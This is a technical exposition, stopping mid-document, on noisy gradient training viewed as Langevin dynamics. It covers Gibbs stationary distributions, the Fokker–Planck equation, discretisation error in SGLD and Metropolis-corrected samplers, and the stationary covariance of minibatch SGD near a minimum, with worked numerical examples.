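# Noisy gradient training as Langevin dynamics: Gibbs distributions over weights and the generalisation bounds they give

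## Noisy training, temperature and the generalisation gap

Noisy gradient training adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps down the gradient of the loss, a measure of error, with random noise added to each step. If the noise has a suitable form, training follows Langevin dynamics, the mathematics that physicists use to describe a speck of dust moving in a liquid. Over a long enough time, the probability of finding the network at a given setting of the weights falls exponentially as the loss at that setting rises. This is a Gibbs distribution, and its formula makes it possible to bound how much worse the network will do on new data than on its training data.

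### The gap, and why counting weights does not explain it

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, among them frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of the images and hold back the other 10,000. The training error is the fraction of the 50,000 that the network misclassifies. The true error is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh image from the same source, and the held-back images supply an estimate of it, the test error. More generally, if ℓ(w, x) is the loss of weights w on example x, the two quantities are

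$$\hat L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,x_i),\qquad L(w)=\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(w,x)],$$

and the generalisation gap is L(w) minus L̂(w), error on new data minus error on the training data.

For weights w fixed before seeing any data, the training error L̂(w) is an average of n independent terms with mean L(w), the true error, so the two differ by an amount of order 1/√n. Catoni (2007) points out in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that trained weights depend on the sample, so their training error is no longer an average of independent terms and its expectation is no longer the true error. A generalisation guarantee therefore has to account for how the weights were chosen.

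The classical way to do so is to prove a guarantee that holds for every model in a class at once. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives a readable account of the theory. Its central quantity is the capacity of the class, roughly how flexibly the class can fit any sample. As the sample grows, training error approaches true error uniformly over the class if and only if the capacity is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights. The bounds scale roughly as the square root of the ratio of capacity to n, the number of training examples. With 1.65 million weights standing in for capacity and 50,000 images, that comes to more than 5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning no better than what guessing achieves.

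Tighter counting would not make the approach work. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network of that size on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It reached 100% training accuracy both times, but its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%.

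Both runs used the same architecture and number of weights. A bound that depends only on these must hold for the second run, where the gap is 90 percentage points, so it is useless for the first. In this setting, which theorists call the interpolation regime, the model fits even randomly labelled training data almost perfectly, so we cannot infer the true error from a low training error alone. The difference between the runs must come from the data and from how training picks one of the very many weight settings that fit. That choice is random, and we can analyse it through the noise in training.

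### Noise in the steps

The usual training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it draws a random minibatch of B examples, computes the average gradient of the loss on them, and moves the weights a distance proportional to the step size η against that gradient:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in \text{batch}_k}\nabla \ell(w_k,x_i).$$

Averaged over random draws of the minibatch, the minibatch gradient equals the gradient of the full training loss. In any one step it differs by a random error whose typical size shrinks as 1/√B, so a minibatch of 100 gives a tenth of the error of a single example. This error, multiplied by η, is the noise in the step. It is a by-product of using minibatches to save computation, and its strength varies with the direction in weight space and from place to place. A variant called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) also adds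 to every minibatch step a Gaussian random vector of equal strength in all directions.

The name goes back to Paul Langevin, who in 1908 applied Newton's second law to a single particle suspended in a liquid. Lemons and Gythiel (1997), in *Paul Langevin's 1908 paper "On the Theory of Brownian Motion"*, give the text in English. For a particle of mass m and radius a in a liquid of viscosity μ, Langevin wrote

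$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-6\pi\mu a\frac{dx}{dt}+X.$$

The first term on the right is viscous drag. The second, which Langevin called the "complementary force", is the net effect of irregular molecular impacts. It is positive as often as negative, and it keeps the particle moving when drag alone would stop it. Langevin deduced that the mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time and to temperature.

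To get from Langevin's equation to training, one adds a force that pulls the particle down a slope, which the equation lacks, and drops the inertia. Dropping the inertia is reasonable because, by Langevin's numbers, the particle's velocity settles to its steady statistics within about 10⁻⁸ seconds. On any longer timescale, the particle drifts downhill at a speed proportional to the slope while random impacts jostle it. If the particle's position represents the list of all the weights and its height represents the training loss, this is gradient descent with noise.

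The slope pulls the particle towards the bottom, while the kicks scatter it up the sides. Over time these effects balance, giving a stationary distribution over positions, which the dynamics leave unchanged. If a thousand copies of the particle start out spread according to this distribution, each one keeps moving but the overall spread stays the same. *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in ℝᵈ* (Gelfand and Mitter, 1990) states that, at a fixed temperature T, Langevin motion on a suitably behaved landscape U has exactly one stationary distribution, with density proportional to exp(−U/T). Everything that follows relies on this result.

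### The Gibbs distribution with three weight settings

In the form that learning theory uses, the Gibbs distribution has two ingredients besides the training loss. One is a prior π, a distribution over weights that the statistician fixes without looking at the training data; for networks it is commonly a Gaussian centred on zero. The other is the inverse temperature β, a number that sets how strongly low training loss is favoured. With them,

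$$G_\beta(w)=\frac{\pi(w)\,e^{-\beta \hat L(w)}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\left[e^{-\beta \hat L(w)}\right].$$

The normalising constant Z is the partition function, and −ln Z is the free energy. Many authors call the resulting distribution the Gibbs posterior because the formula reweights the prior using the data.

Suppose a model has only three possible weight settings. Setting A fits the training data perfectly, but the prior gives it little probability. Setting B fits slightly less well but has most of the prior probability, and setting C fits badly.

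| Setting | Prior | Training loss | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.552 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.448 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.0001 |

The β = 20 column comes from multiplying each prior probability by exp(−20 × loss), which gives 0.1, 0.081 and 0.00001, and dividing by their sum, Z = 0.181. At β = 0 the distribution is the prior. At the higher temperature, β = 2, it is still close to the prior, and setting B has most of the probability. At β = 20, C has almost no probability, and A is more probable than B despite its small prior. As β grows without limit, all the probability goes to A.

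To measure how far the data have moved the distribution, theorists use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which for a distribution ρ and the prior π is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(w)}{\pi(w)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. In the example it is 0.06 nats at β = 2 and 0.81 at β = 20, and it tends to ln 10, about 2.30, as β goes to infinity. The average training loss falls as the divergence grows, from 0.21 under the prior to 0.149 at β = 2 and 0.045 at β = 20.

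The Gibbs distribution makes this trade as well as any distribution can. An identity that Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) use in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* shows why. For any distribution ρ over weights,

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[\hat L(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=-\ln Z_\beta+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,G_\beta).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when ρ is the Gibbs distribution, so the Gibbs distribution minimises the left-hand side. The minimum is the free energy. In the example at β = 20, the left-hand side is 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71 for the Gibbs distribution, 0 + 2.30 = 2.30 for always choosing the perfect fit A, and 4.20 + 0 = 4.20 for sampling from the prior, which ignores the data.

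The divergence matters for generalisation because it measures how much the weights depend on the sample, and this dependence causes the generalisation gap. At β = 0 the weights are drawn from the prior, independently of the data, so the gap is zero on average. For larger β, PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee a small gap for a randomly drawn predictor when the KL divergence of its distribution from the prior is small relative to n. The number of weights does not appear directly in these bounds. A network with a million weights can have a modest KL divergence if its Gibbs distribution does not concentrate on a tiny fraction of the prior's mass.

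### What value of β is natural

In all the formulas below, β multiplies the average training loss over the n examples. Maurer and colleagues use this convention, as does Catoni, but it is far from universal, so a "temperature of one" can mean very different things in different papers.

The link to Bayesian statistics fixes the scale. Suppose the model assigns probability p(x | w) to an example, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, ℓ(w, x) = −ln p(x | w). Then

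$$e^{-\beta \hat L(w)}=\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\,|\,w)^{\beta/n}.$$

At β = n the exponent is one, and the Gibbs distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior: the prior times the product of the likelihoods, normalised by the marginal likelihood Z. With n = 50,000 and β = 5,000, each image counts as a tenth of an observation; with β = 500,000, each counts as ten. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Welling and Teh (2011) sum the log-likelihoods over the data rather than average them, so their algorithm has temperature one in their units and β = n in the units used here. For losses that are not negative log-likelihoods, such as the error rate, the formula still defines a distribution, but β = n no longer has this Bayesian meaning.

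### Where the ideas came from

Langevin's equation entered optimisation as a way to escape local minima. Gelfand and Mitter studied gradient steps with added Gaussian noise that gradually shrinks to zero, in *Recursive stochastic algorithms for global optimization in ℝᵈ* (a 1990 report, published in a journal in 1991). They proved that under suitable conditions the steps converge to the global minima, but they did not study generalisation. Physicists took up that question at about the same time. *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) derived a Gibbs distribution over networks of one architecture and used it to calculate the probability of a correct prediction on a new example. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that when the weights vary continuously and the training error is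 smooth in them, the generalisation error eventually falls as one over the number of examples. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assumed that noisy training leads to a Gibbs distribution with a temperature. These physics results were predictions for simplified models. Catoni's 2007 monograph, subtitled "The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning", used the same distributions in PAC-Bayes theory, where the results are guarantees that hold for any data source, provided the examples are independent. In 2011 Welling and Teh introduced a practical algorithm, SGLD, which samples approximately from the posterior using only minibatches. They claimed an "in-built protection against overfitting", but their paper does not bound the generalisation gap.

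Getting a numerical generalisation bound means answering four questions in order. The first is what stationary distribution the training algorithm has. For idealised Langevin dynamics it is a Gibbs distribution, but Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that the uneven noise of plain SGD need not lead to one. The second is whether training runs long enough to reach that distribution. The third is what bound on the generalisation gap follows, and how it changes with β. The fourth is whether the bound is useful, which depends on whether it is below the error of guessing at the temperatures where networks perform well, and whether it differs enough to distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels.

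## Writing noisy training as Langevin dynamics and finding its stationary distribution

### From steps to a continuous motion

The full-batch version of noisy training repeats one operation. It moves the weights down the gradient of the training loss and then adds Gaussian noise:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\nabla\hat L(w_k)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi_k,$$

where ξₖ is a fresh vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Every weight therefore receives a kick of variance 2η/β at every step. With η = 0.01 and β = 50,000, which is the Bayesian value β = n for the CIFAR-10 training set, a kick has a standard deviation of 0.00063.

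The factor η in the variance keeps the noise alive when the steps become small. Measure training time as t = kη, the number of steps times the step size. In time t the algorithm takes t/η steps, and because the kicks are independent their variances add up to (t/η)(2η/β) = 2t/β, whatever the step size. Kicks with a variance proportional to η² would add up to something proportional to ηt and vanish in the limit, while kicks of fixed variance would add up to infinity. With the scaling above, the limit of ever smaller steps is a stochastic differential equation, the Langevin equation of machine learning:

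$$dw=-\nabla\hat L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta}}\;dB(t).$$

Here B(t) is Brownian motion, a random path whose increments over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian, with variance equal to the length of the interval. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) starts from this pair of equations with the same convention for β.

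Two runs with different random numbers end at different weights, so we follow the probability density p(w, t) of the weights at time t. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) recommends this view whenever the noise in the gradient stays bounded or grows as the step size shrinks. In Langevin training the gradient noise grows, because adding noise of variance 2η/β to the weights at each step is equivalent to a gradient error of variance 2/(ηβ).

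### The Fokker–Planck equation and the vanishing current

The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density p changes. To derive it, write U for the function that training descends, which for the moment is just the training loss. Take any smooth test function φ of the weights that vanishes far away, and ask how much its average changes in one step. Expanding φ to second order in the displacement, and using the fact that the kicks have mean zero and variance 2η/β, gives

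$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi(w_{k+1})\,|\,w_k=w]-\varphi(w)=\eta\left(-\nabla U\cdot\nabla\varphi+\frac1\beta\nabla^2\varphi\right)+O(\eta^2).$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the gradient step. The second comes from the noise, which contributes at order η because its variance is of order η. Now average over w with density p, divide by η and let η go to zero. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from φ onto p, and since the result holds for every φ,

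$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot J,\qquad J=-p\,\nabla U-\frac1\beta\nabla p.$$

The vector field J is the probability current, the net flow of probability past each point. Its first part carries probability downhill, and its second part spreads probability from regions of high density to regions of low density, as heat spreads through a metal bar. The equation for p is a conservation law, so the density at a point rises when more probability flows in than out.

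Finding a stationary distribution means finding a density for which nothing changes, and the Gibbs density passes the test in four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
G(w)&=\frac{e^{-\beta U(w)}}{Z},\\
\nabla G&=-\beta\,G\,\nabla U,\\
-\frac1\beta\nabla G&=G\,\nabla U,\\
J&=-G\,\nabla U+G\,\nabla U=0.
\end{aligned}$$

At the Gibbs distribution, downhill drift and outward spreading cancel at every point in weight space, so the probability current is zero. This is thermal equilibrium, a stronger condition than stationarity, which only requires inflow to equal outflow at each point. A steady circulating current would also keep the density constant.

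If the noise strength varies with the weights, so that its variance is 2ησ²(w)/β, the spreading term becomes −∇(σ²p)/β and the Gibbs density no longer makes the current vanish. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) work out several such cases in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*. If σ² = L̂ + α for a constant α > 0, so that noise is stronger where the loss is higher, the stationary density is proportional to (L̂ + α) raised to the power −(β + 1). The density then falls as a power law in L̂ + α, rather than exponentially with the loss.

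Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) observe in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* that noise can be unequal across directions without changing the stationary distribution, as long as the gradient and the noise covariance are multiplied by the same fixed positive definite matrix Σ. The current becomes −Σ(G∇U + ∇G/β), and the bracket is still zero. Plain SGD needs separate treatment because its gradient step is not matched to the minibatch noise in this way.

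Tsipory and colleagues note that a zero current does not rule out explosion, in which the weights diverge to infinity in finite time. They prove separately that Langevin training with weight decay does not explode.

### Weight decay, walls and the prior

So far the Gibbs density contains the training loss and no prior. The prior enters through a second force on the weights. Weight decay is the common practice of pulling every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, and if its strength is λ/β, the Langevin equation becomes

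$$dw=-\nabla\hat L(w)\,dt-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,w\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta}}\;dB(t).$$

Training now descends U(w) = L̂(w) + λ‖w‖²/(2β), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Substituting this into the Gibbs density gives

$$e^{-\beta U(w)}=e^{-\beta\hat L(w)}\,e^{-\lambda\|w\|^2/2}.$$

The β multiplying U cancels the β dividing λ, leaving the loss factor times a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. This prior is the same at every temperature. Fixing the weight-decay coefficient at c and varying β instead gives λ = cβ, so the prior has variance 1/(cβ) and narrows as the temperature falls. Both conventions occur in the literature, so two bounds that look alike may refer to different priors.

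The weight-decay coefficient λ/β is usually small. Standard initialisation schemes give the weights in a layer of width 256 a variance of about 1/256, so a prior that matches the initialisation has λ = 256. At β = 50,000 the coefficient is then 256/50,000, or about 0.005. With a step size of 0.01, weight decay alone takes about 19,500 steps to shrink a weight by a factor of e. Harel and colleagues found that decay of this strength seemed to have no significant effect at practical timescales. To give layers different priors, Tsipory and colleagues replace the single number λ with a matrix, so that each layer's decay matches the variance of its initial weights.

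The alternative to weight decay is to confine the weights to a box whose walls reflect paths in the perpendicular direction. Harel and colleagues write this as a Langevin equation with an added reflection term, and liken it to weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight. Probability cannot cross a wall, so the probability current must have no component into it. The Gibbs density satisfies this condition because its current is zero everywhere. The stationary density is therefore proportional to exp(−βL̂) inside the box and zero outside, which is the Gibbs distribution with a uniform prior on the box.

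Without weight decay or walls that confine the weights, there may be no stationary distribution, because the partition function, the integral of exp(−βL̂) over all of weight space, can diverge. For example, suppose a model with two weights and one training example has loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/2. The loss doesn't change along any line on which w₁ + w₂ is constant, and these lines are infinitely long, so the integral diverges. The integral can also diverge for classifiers. Once a network separates the training classes, scaling up its outputs drives the usual logistic loss towards zero, so exp(−βL̂) tends to 1 over an unbounded region.

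In a flat direction the Langevin equation reduces to Brownian motion, and the weight's variance grows without limit as 2t/β. After a million steps at η = 0.01 and β = 50,000, the variance is 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.63. Weight decay with λ = 256 would hold the same weight to a standard deviation of 0.0625. The training loss is never negative, so exp(−βL̂) is at most 1, and the partition function with a Gaussian prior is at most the integral of the prior, which is 1.

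Raginsky and colleagues use a different condition, dissipativity, to get a normalisable density. It requires the component of the gradient pointing away from the origin to grow with distance from the origin, so that the loss itself is bowl-shaped far out. The networks and losses in use generally don't satisfy this condition without weight decay.

Harel and colleagues argue that some such confinement also seems essential for generalisation as training time goes to infinity, unless the architecture limits what the model can fit. An expressive network with unconfined weights is likely to fit even random labels eventually.

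### What minibatches add

SGLD replaces the full gradient with the minibatch gradient gₖ that SGD uses:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,g_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi_k.$$

With B = 100 and n = 50,000, the gradient costs one five-hundredth as much. (If there is a prior, the update also includes its weight-decay term.) Each step now contains two kinds of noise. The injected noise has variance 2η/β in every direction. The minibatch noise has variance η²C/B, where C is the variance across training examples of the gradient's component in the direction considered. Their ratio is

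$$r=\frac{\eta^2C/B}{2\eta/\beta}=\frac{\eta\beta C}{2B}.$$

The injected noise dominates when r is much smaller than 1. This is Welling and Teh's condition, rewritten for a loss that averages over examples. They applied it to the direction with the noisiest gradient, because the injected noise must dominate in every direction for the sample to follow the posterior.

Harel and colleagues trained small image classifiers with SGLD at η = 0.01 and values of β from 0.03n to 2n. At that step size, with β = n = 50,000 and B = 100, the injected variance is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per step and the minibatch variance is C × 10⁻⁶, so r = 2.5C. In a direction where the per-example gradients have variance 0.01, the minibatch contributes 1/40 as much noise variance as the injection, and the algorithm is close to full-batch Langevin. Where the variance is 1, the minibatch contributes 2.5 times as much as the injection.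 Reducing r to 1/40 there would take a step size of 0.0001, a minibatch of 10,000 images, or a hundredfold rise in temperature.

In principle, a small enough step size η always makes the minibatch noise negligible, because its variance per step falls as η² while the number of steps per unit of time grows only as 1/η. Over time t, the minibatch noise adds variance ηtC/B, which tends to zero with η, while the injected noise adds 2t/β whatever the step size. *Deterministic Envelopes for Tamed SGLD* (2026) studies a modified SGLD whose stationary distributions approach the intended one as the step size goes to zero. Its condition on the minibatch noise holds for any fixed minibatch size, even a single example.

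Welling and Teh used this scaling by letting the step size decay during the run. They required the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the weights can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the minibatch noise dies away. In a demonstration with two parameters, 100 data points and one data point per minibatch, they lowered the step size a hundredfold over 10,000 passes through the data. Minibatch noise was larger than injected noise at the start and smaller by the end, and the samples reproduced a posterior with two peaks. Because the chain slows as its steps shrink, practitioners often stop the decay or use a constant step, and the algorithm's stationary distribution then differs from the Gibbs distribution.

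### A quadratic loss, worked through

A single weight x with loss ax²/2, where a is the curvature, shows how large the difference is. No prior is needed because the loss already confines x. The stationary distribution of the continuous motion is the Gibbs density, proportional to exp(−βax²/2), which is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(βa).

The discrete algorithm with the full gradient multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and adds a kick:

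$$x_{k+1}=(1-\eta a)\,x_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi_k.$$

If the variance v no longer changes from one step to the next, it must satisfy v = (1 − ηa)²v + 2η/β. Collecting the terms in v gives v(2ηa − η²a²) = 2η/β, and so

$$v=\frac{1}{\beta a\,(1-\eta a/2)}.$$

The finite step size leaves the sample Gaussian but makes it too wide, as though the inverse temperature were β(1 − ηa/2) instead of β. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves a similar formula for the variance, ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)), for gradient descent on this loss with Gaussian gradient errors of variance σ² and no injected noise. Setting σ² = 2/(ηβ) recovers the expression above.

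For a = 10 and β = 50,000, the Gibbs variance is 2 × 10⁻⁶, a standard deviation of 0.0014. The discrete algorithm produces these multiples of that variance:

| Step size η | ηa | Variance divided by Gibbs variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.19 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 or more | 2 or more | no stationary distribution |

At η = 0.1 each gradient step lands exactly on the minimum and then the algorithm adds noise, so the variance is that of a single noise term, which is twice the Gibbs value. When η exceeds 2/a = 0.2, each gradient step overshoots the minimum and ends up farther from it than it started. At η = 0.21 each step multiplies x by −1.1, so a displacement of 0.001 grows to about 14 in a hundred steps.

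Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, note that gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable once the step exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. Below that limit, the finite step raises the effective temperature more in directions of higher curvature, so no single temperature describes the sample. With η = 0.1 and β = 50,000, a direction of curvature 10 behaves as though β were 25,000, and a direction of curvature 0.1 as though it were 49,750.

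Minibatch noise adds to the heating. If its variance does not depend on x, the same calculation gives

$$v=\frac{1}{\beta a}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-\eta a/2},$$

with r the noise ratio from above. For η = 0.01 and a = 10, the step size alone raises the variance by 5%. With r = 2.5 as well, the variance is 3.7 times the Gibbs value. Mandt and colleagues reached the same qualitative conclusion for SGLD near a minimum in many dimensions: at a constant step size it generally overestimates the spread of the posterior. They also ran SGLD on three small regression problems and fitted a Gaussian to its output. The KL divergence between that Gaussian and an approximation to the posterior was 2.9 on a wine-quality dataset, 4.5 on a protein dataset and 0.9 on a skin-colour dataset. For comparison, a variant that corrects for the full covariance of the gradient noise scored 0.8, 1.3 and 0.005.

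Matching the variance would not be enough to match the distribution. In *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, Paulin and Whalley (2026) derive the variance formula in units where the Gibbs distribution is a standard Gaussian, then replace the gradient noise with noise that is usually zero and occasionally very large. This leaves the stationary variance unchanged, but the stationary distribution can be much further from the Gaussian at the same step size.

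The discrete chain behaves worse for losses steeper than a quadratic. For the loss x⁴/4, the noiseless step multiplies x by (1 − ηx²), whose absolute value exceeds 1 when x² > 2/η. At η = 0.01, this happens when |x| is above about 14. The continuous motion has a Gibbs distribution, but the Gaussian noise eventually pushes the discrete chain past the threshold, and the chain diverges. Tamed versions of SGLD limit the effect of very large gradients for this reason.

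### Which samplers keep the Gibbs distribution exactly

The full-batch update with a constant step is called the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. It does not leave the Gibbs distribution invariant, as the quadratic example shows. If the chain starts with the correct variance 1/(βa), one step increases the variance by η²a/β.

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm repairs this with a test. It treats the Langevin step from w as a proposal w′ and accepts it with probability

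$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{G(w')\,q(w\,|\,w')}{G(w)\,q(w'\,|\,w)}\right),$$

where q(w′ | w) is the Gaussian density of proposing w′ from w. If the test fails, the chain stays at w for that step. The partition function appears in both G(w′) and G(w) and cancels, so nobody has to compute it. To see why the Gibbs distribution is now exactly stationary, multiply the probability of being at w, the density of proposing w′ and the probability of accepting it. The product is the smaller of G(w)q(w′ | w) and G(w′)q(w | w′), which does not change when w and w′ swap places. In equilibrium, as much probability therefore moves from w to w′ as moves back.

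On the quadratic loss the acceptance probability simplifies to min(1, exp(−βηa²(x′² − x²)/4)). The algorithm accepts every move towards the minimum and rejects just enough of the moves away from it to remove the excess heat. Step sizes above 2/a no longer make the chain diverge, though the algorithm may reject most proposals, so that the chain hardly moves.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the same test with a better proposal. It gives each weight a momentum, drawn afresh from a Gaussian of variance 1/β, and lets the weights roll across the landscape U for a while without friction or noise. The quantity to preserve is the total energy H = U(w) + ‖p‖²/2, where p is now the momentum, and the joint density is proportional to exp(−βH). A computer simulates the rolling with the leapfrog scheme:

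1. Change the momentum by −(ε/2)∇U(w).
2. Change the weights by ε times the momentum.
3. Change the momentum by −(ε/2)∇U(w) again, at the new weights.

After several rounds the algorithm accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(−β(H′ − H))). Each substep shifts one set of variables by an amount that depends only on the other set, so the scheme preserves volume. Running it from the end point with the momentum reversed leads back to the start. The earlier argument for equal flows in both directions therefore still applies, and the Gibbs distribution is exactly invariant.

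A single leapfrog round changes the weights by −(ε²/2)∇U + εp, which is the Langevin proposal with η = ε²/2. Several rounds carry the weights further in one direction before the next random draw. Welling and Teh point out that this avoids the inefficient random walk of Langevin dynamics. Without the acceptance test, the leapfrog errors would bias Hamiltonian Monte Carlo too.

| Sampler | Gradient | Acceptance test | Gibbs distribution exactly invariant? |
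|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics in continuous time | full | none | yes |
| Unadjusted Langevin, constant step | full | none | no, though the error vanishes as η → 0 |
| SGLD, constant step | minibatch | none | no, though the error vanishes as η → 0 |
| Metropolis-adjusted Langevin | full | yes | yes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | full, several per proposal | yes | yes |

To keep the stationary distribution exact, the accept-reject test needs the change in training loss over all n examples. Any error in that change is multiplied by β in the exponent, so at β = 50,000 a minibatch estimate can have very little error. Welling and Teh dropped the test for this reason, relying on the rejection rate tending to zero as the step shrinks. Harel and colleagues suggest restoring it to get a generalisation bound for a discrete algorithm, since the alternative is to approximate the discrete chain's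 stationary distribution, and the error terms can grow with the number of weights until the bound is vacuous.

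## Checking whether plain minibatch SGD has a Gibbs distribution

Plain SGD has no injected noise, so all of its randomness comes from the choice of minibatch. Its stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution only if that randomness behaves like the noise in Langevin dynamics, which is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space. In neural networks it usually doesn't. A corrected Gibbs distribution may still describe the weights, depending on the structure of the noise, the step size and the architecture.

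### The diffusion that matches SGD

Write C(w) for the covariance matrix, across training examples, of the gradient at weights w. If SGD draws its B examples independently with replacement, each step moves the weights by −η∇L̂ on average, and the minibatch noise adds covariance (η/B)C per unit of training time, as it does in SGLD. The continuous motion with the same mean and covariance is

$$dw=-\nabla\hat L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;C(w)^{1/2}\,dB(t).$$

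If C is a constant c times the identity matrix, this is the Langevin equation with 2/β = ηc/B, and SGD has the effective temperature

$$\frac1\beta=\frac{\eta\,c}{2B}.$$

With η = 0.1, B = 100 and c = 0.01, β is 200,000, or 4n for the CIFAR-10 training set. With c = 1 it is 2,000, or 0.04n. The temperature therefore depends on the size of the gradient noise as well as on η/B, and that size varies with the network and the data. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, add that drawing minibatches without replacement multiplies the temperature by 1 − B/n. For CIFAR-10, this lowers the temperature by a fifth at B = 10,000 and removes the noise entirely at B = n.

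The ratio η/B explains the linear scaling rule, under which practitioners multiply the step size by the same factor as the batch size. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) credits Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) with the explanation that multiplying the batch size by κ divides the noise covariance by κ, and multiplying the step size by κ cancels the change. Smith and Le arrived at a similar "noise scale" at about the same time, in a Bayesian analysis of SGD.

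*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the diffusion is a weak approximation of SGD. Over a fixed stretch of training time, the average of any suitably smooth function of the weights is nearly the same for both, and the difference goes to zero as η does. A stationary distribution, however, concerns unlimited time. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that the diffusion takes exponentially longer to settle as η shrinks, so the finite-time guarantee does not carry over to the long run on a loss with several minima.

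### The stationary covariance near a minimum

Mandt and colleagues solved the diffusion near a single minimum by making four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian, which the central limit theorem makes plausible for a minibatch of many examples.
2. Its covariance C is the same throughout the region that the run visits.
3. The steps are small enough for the continuous motion to stand in for the discrete one.
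4. In that region the loss is quadratic, ½wᵀAw, and its Hessian A (the matrix of second derivatives) has only positive eigenvalues.

Under these assumptions the drift shrinks the covariance Σ of the weights at the rate AΣ + ΣA, while the noise adds (η/B)C per unit of time. The stationary distribution is a Gaussian for which the two balance:

$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

Mandt and colleagues expect the assumptions to fail early in training and to hold approximately once the run stays near one minimum. They also found that momentum changes the scale of Σ but not its shape.

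In coordinates along the eigenvectors of A, with curvatures a₁, a₂ and so on, the solution is Σᵢⱼ = (η/B)Cᵢⱼ/(aᵢ + aⱼ). For two weights with curvatures 1 and 10, if η/B = 0.01 and C is the identity, the variances are 0.01/2 = 0.005 in the flat direction and 0.01/20 = 0.0005 in the sharp one. The result is the Gibbs distribution with β = 200, which has variance 1/(βa) in a direction of curvature a.

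If C equals A, the noise is ten times stronger in the sharp direction. Both variances are then 0.005, so the variance in the sharp direction is ten times too large for a Gibbs distribution of the training loss with β = 200. The probability current is still zero, but the distribution is the thermal equilibrium of a different loss, ‖w‖²/2, which is equally curved in both directions. Noise of this kind is realistic. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) treats approximate proportionality between gradient covariance and Hessian as an empirical regularity of neural networks, though not a law.

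A current appears when A and C do not commute, meaning that their eigenvectors point in different directions. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in both directions and correlation 0.5 between them. The variances are 0.005 and 0.0005, exactly as for the identity, but the weights now have a covariance of 0.00045. The current is

$$J(w)=-Q\,\Sigma^{-1}w\,p(w),\qquad Q=A\Sigma-\frac{\eta}{2B}C.$$

The matrix Q is antisymmetric, so J circulates along the ellipses of constant density. In the example, Q has off-diagonal entries of ±0.002, and the flow circles the minimum every 4.7 units of training time, or about 465 steps at η = 0.01 and B = 1. The density does not change over time, and someone who checked only the variances in the two directions would mistake the distribution for Gibbs.

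### Minibatch noise in neural networks

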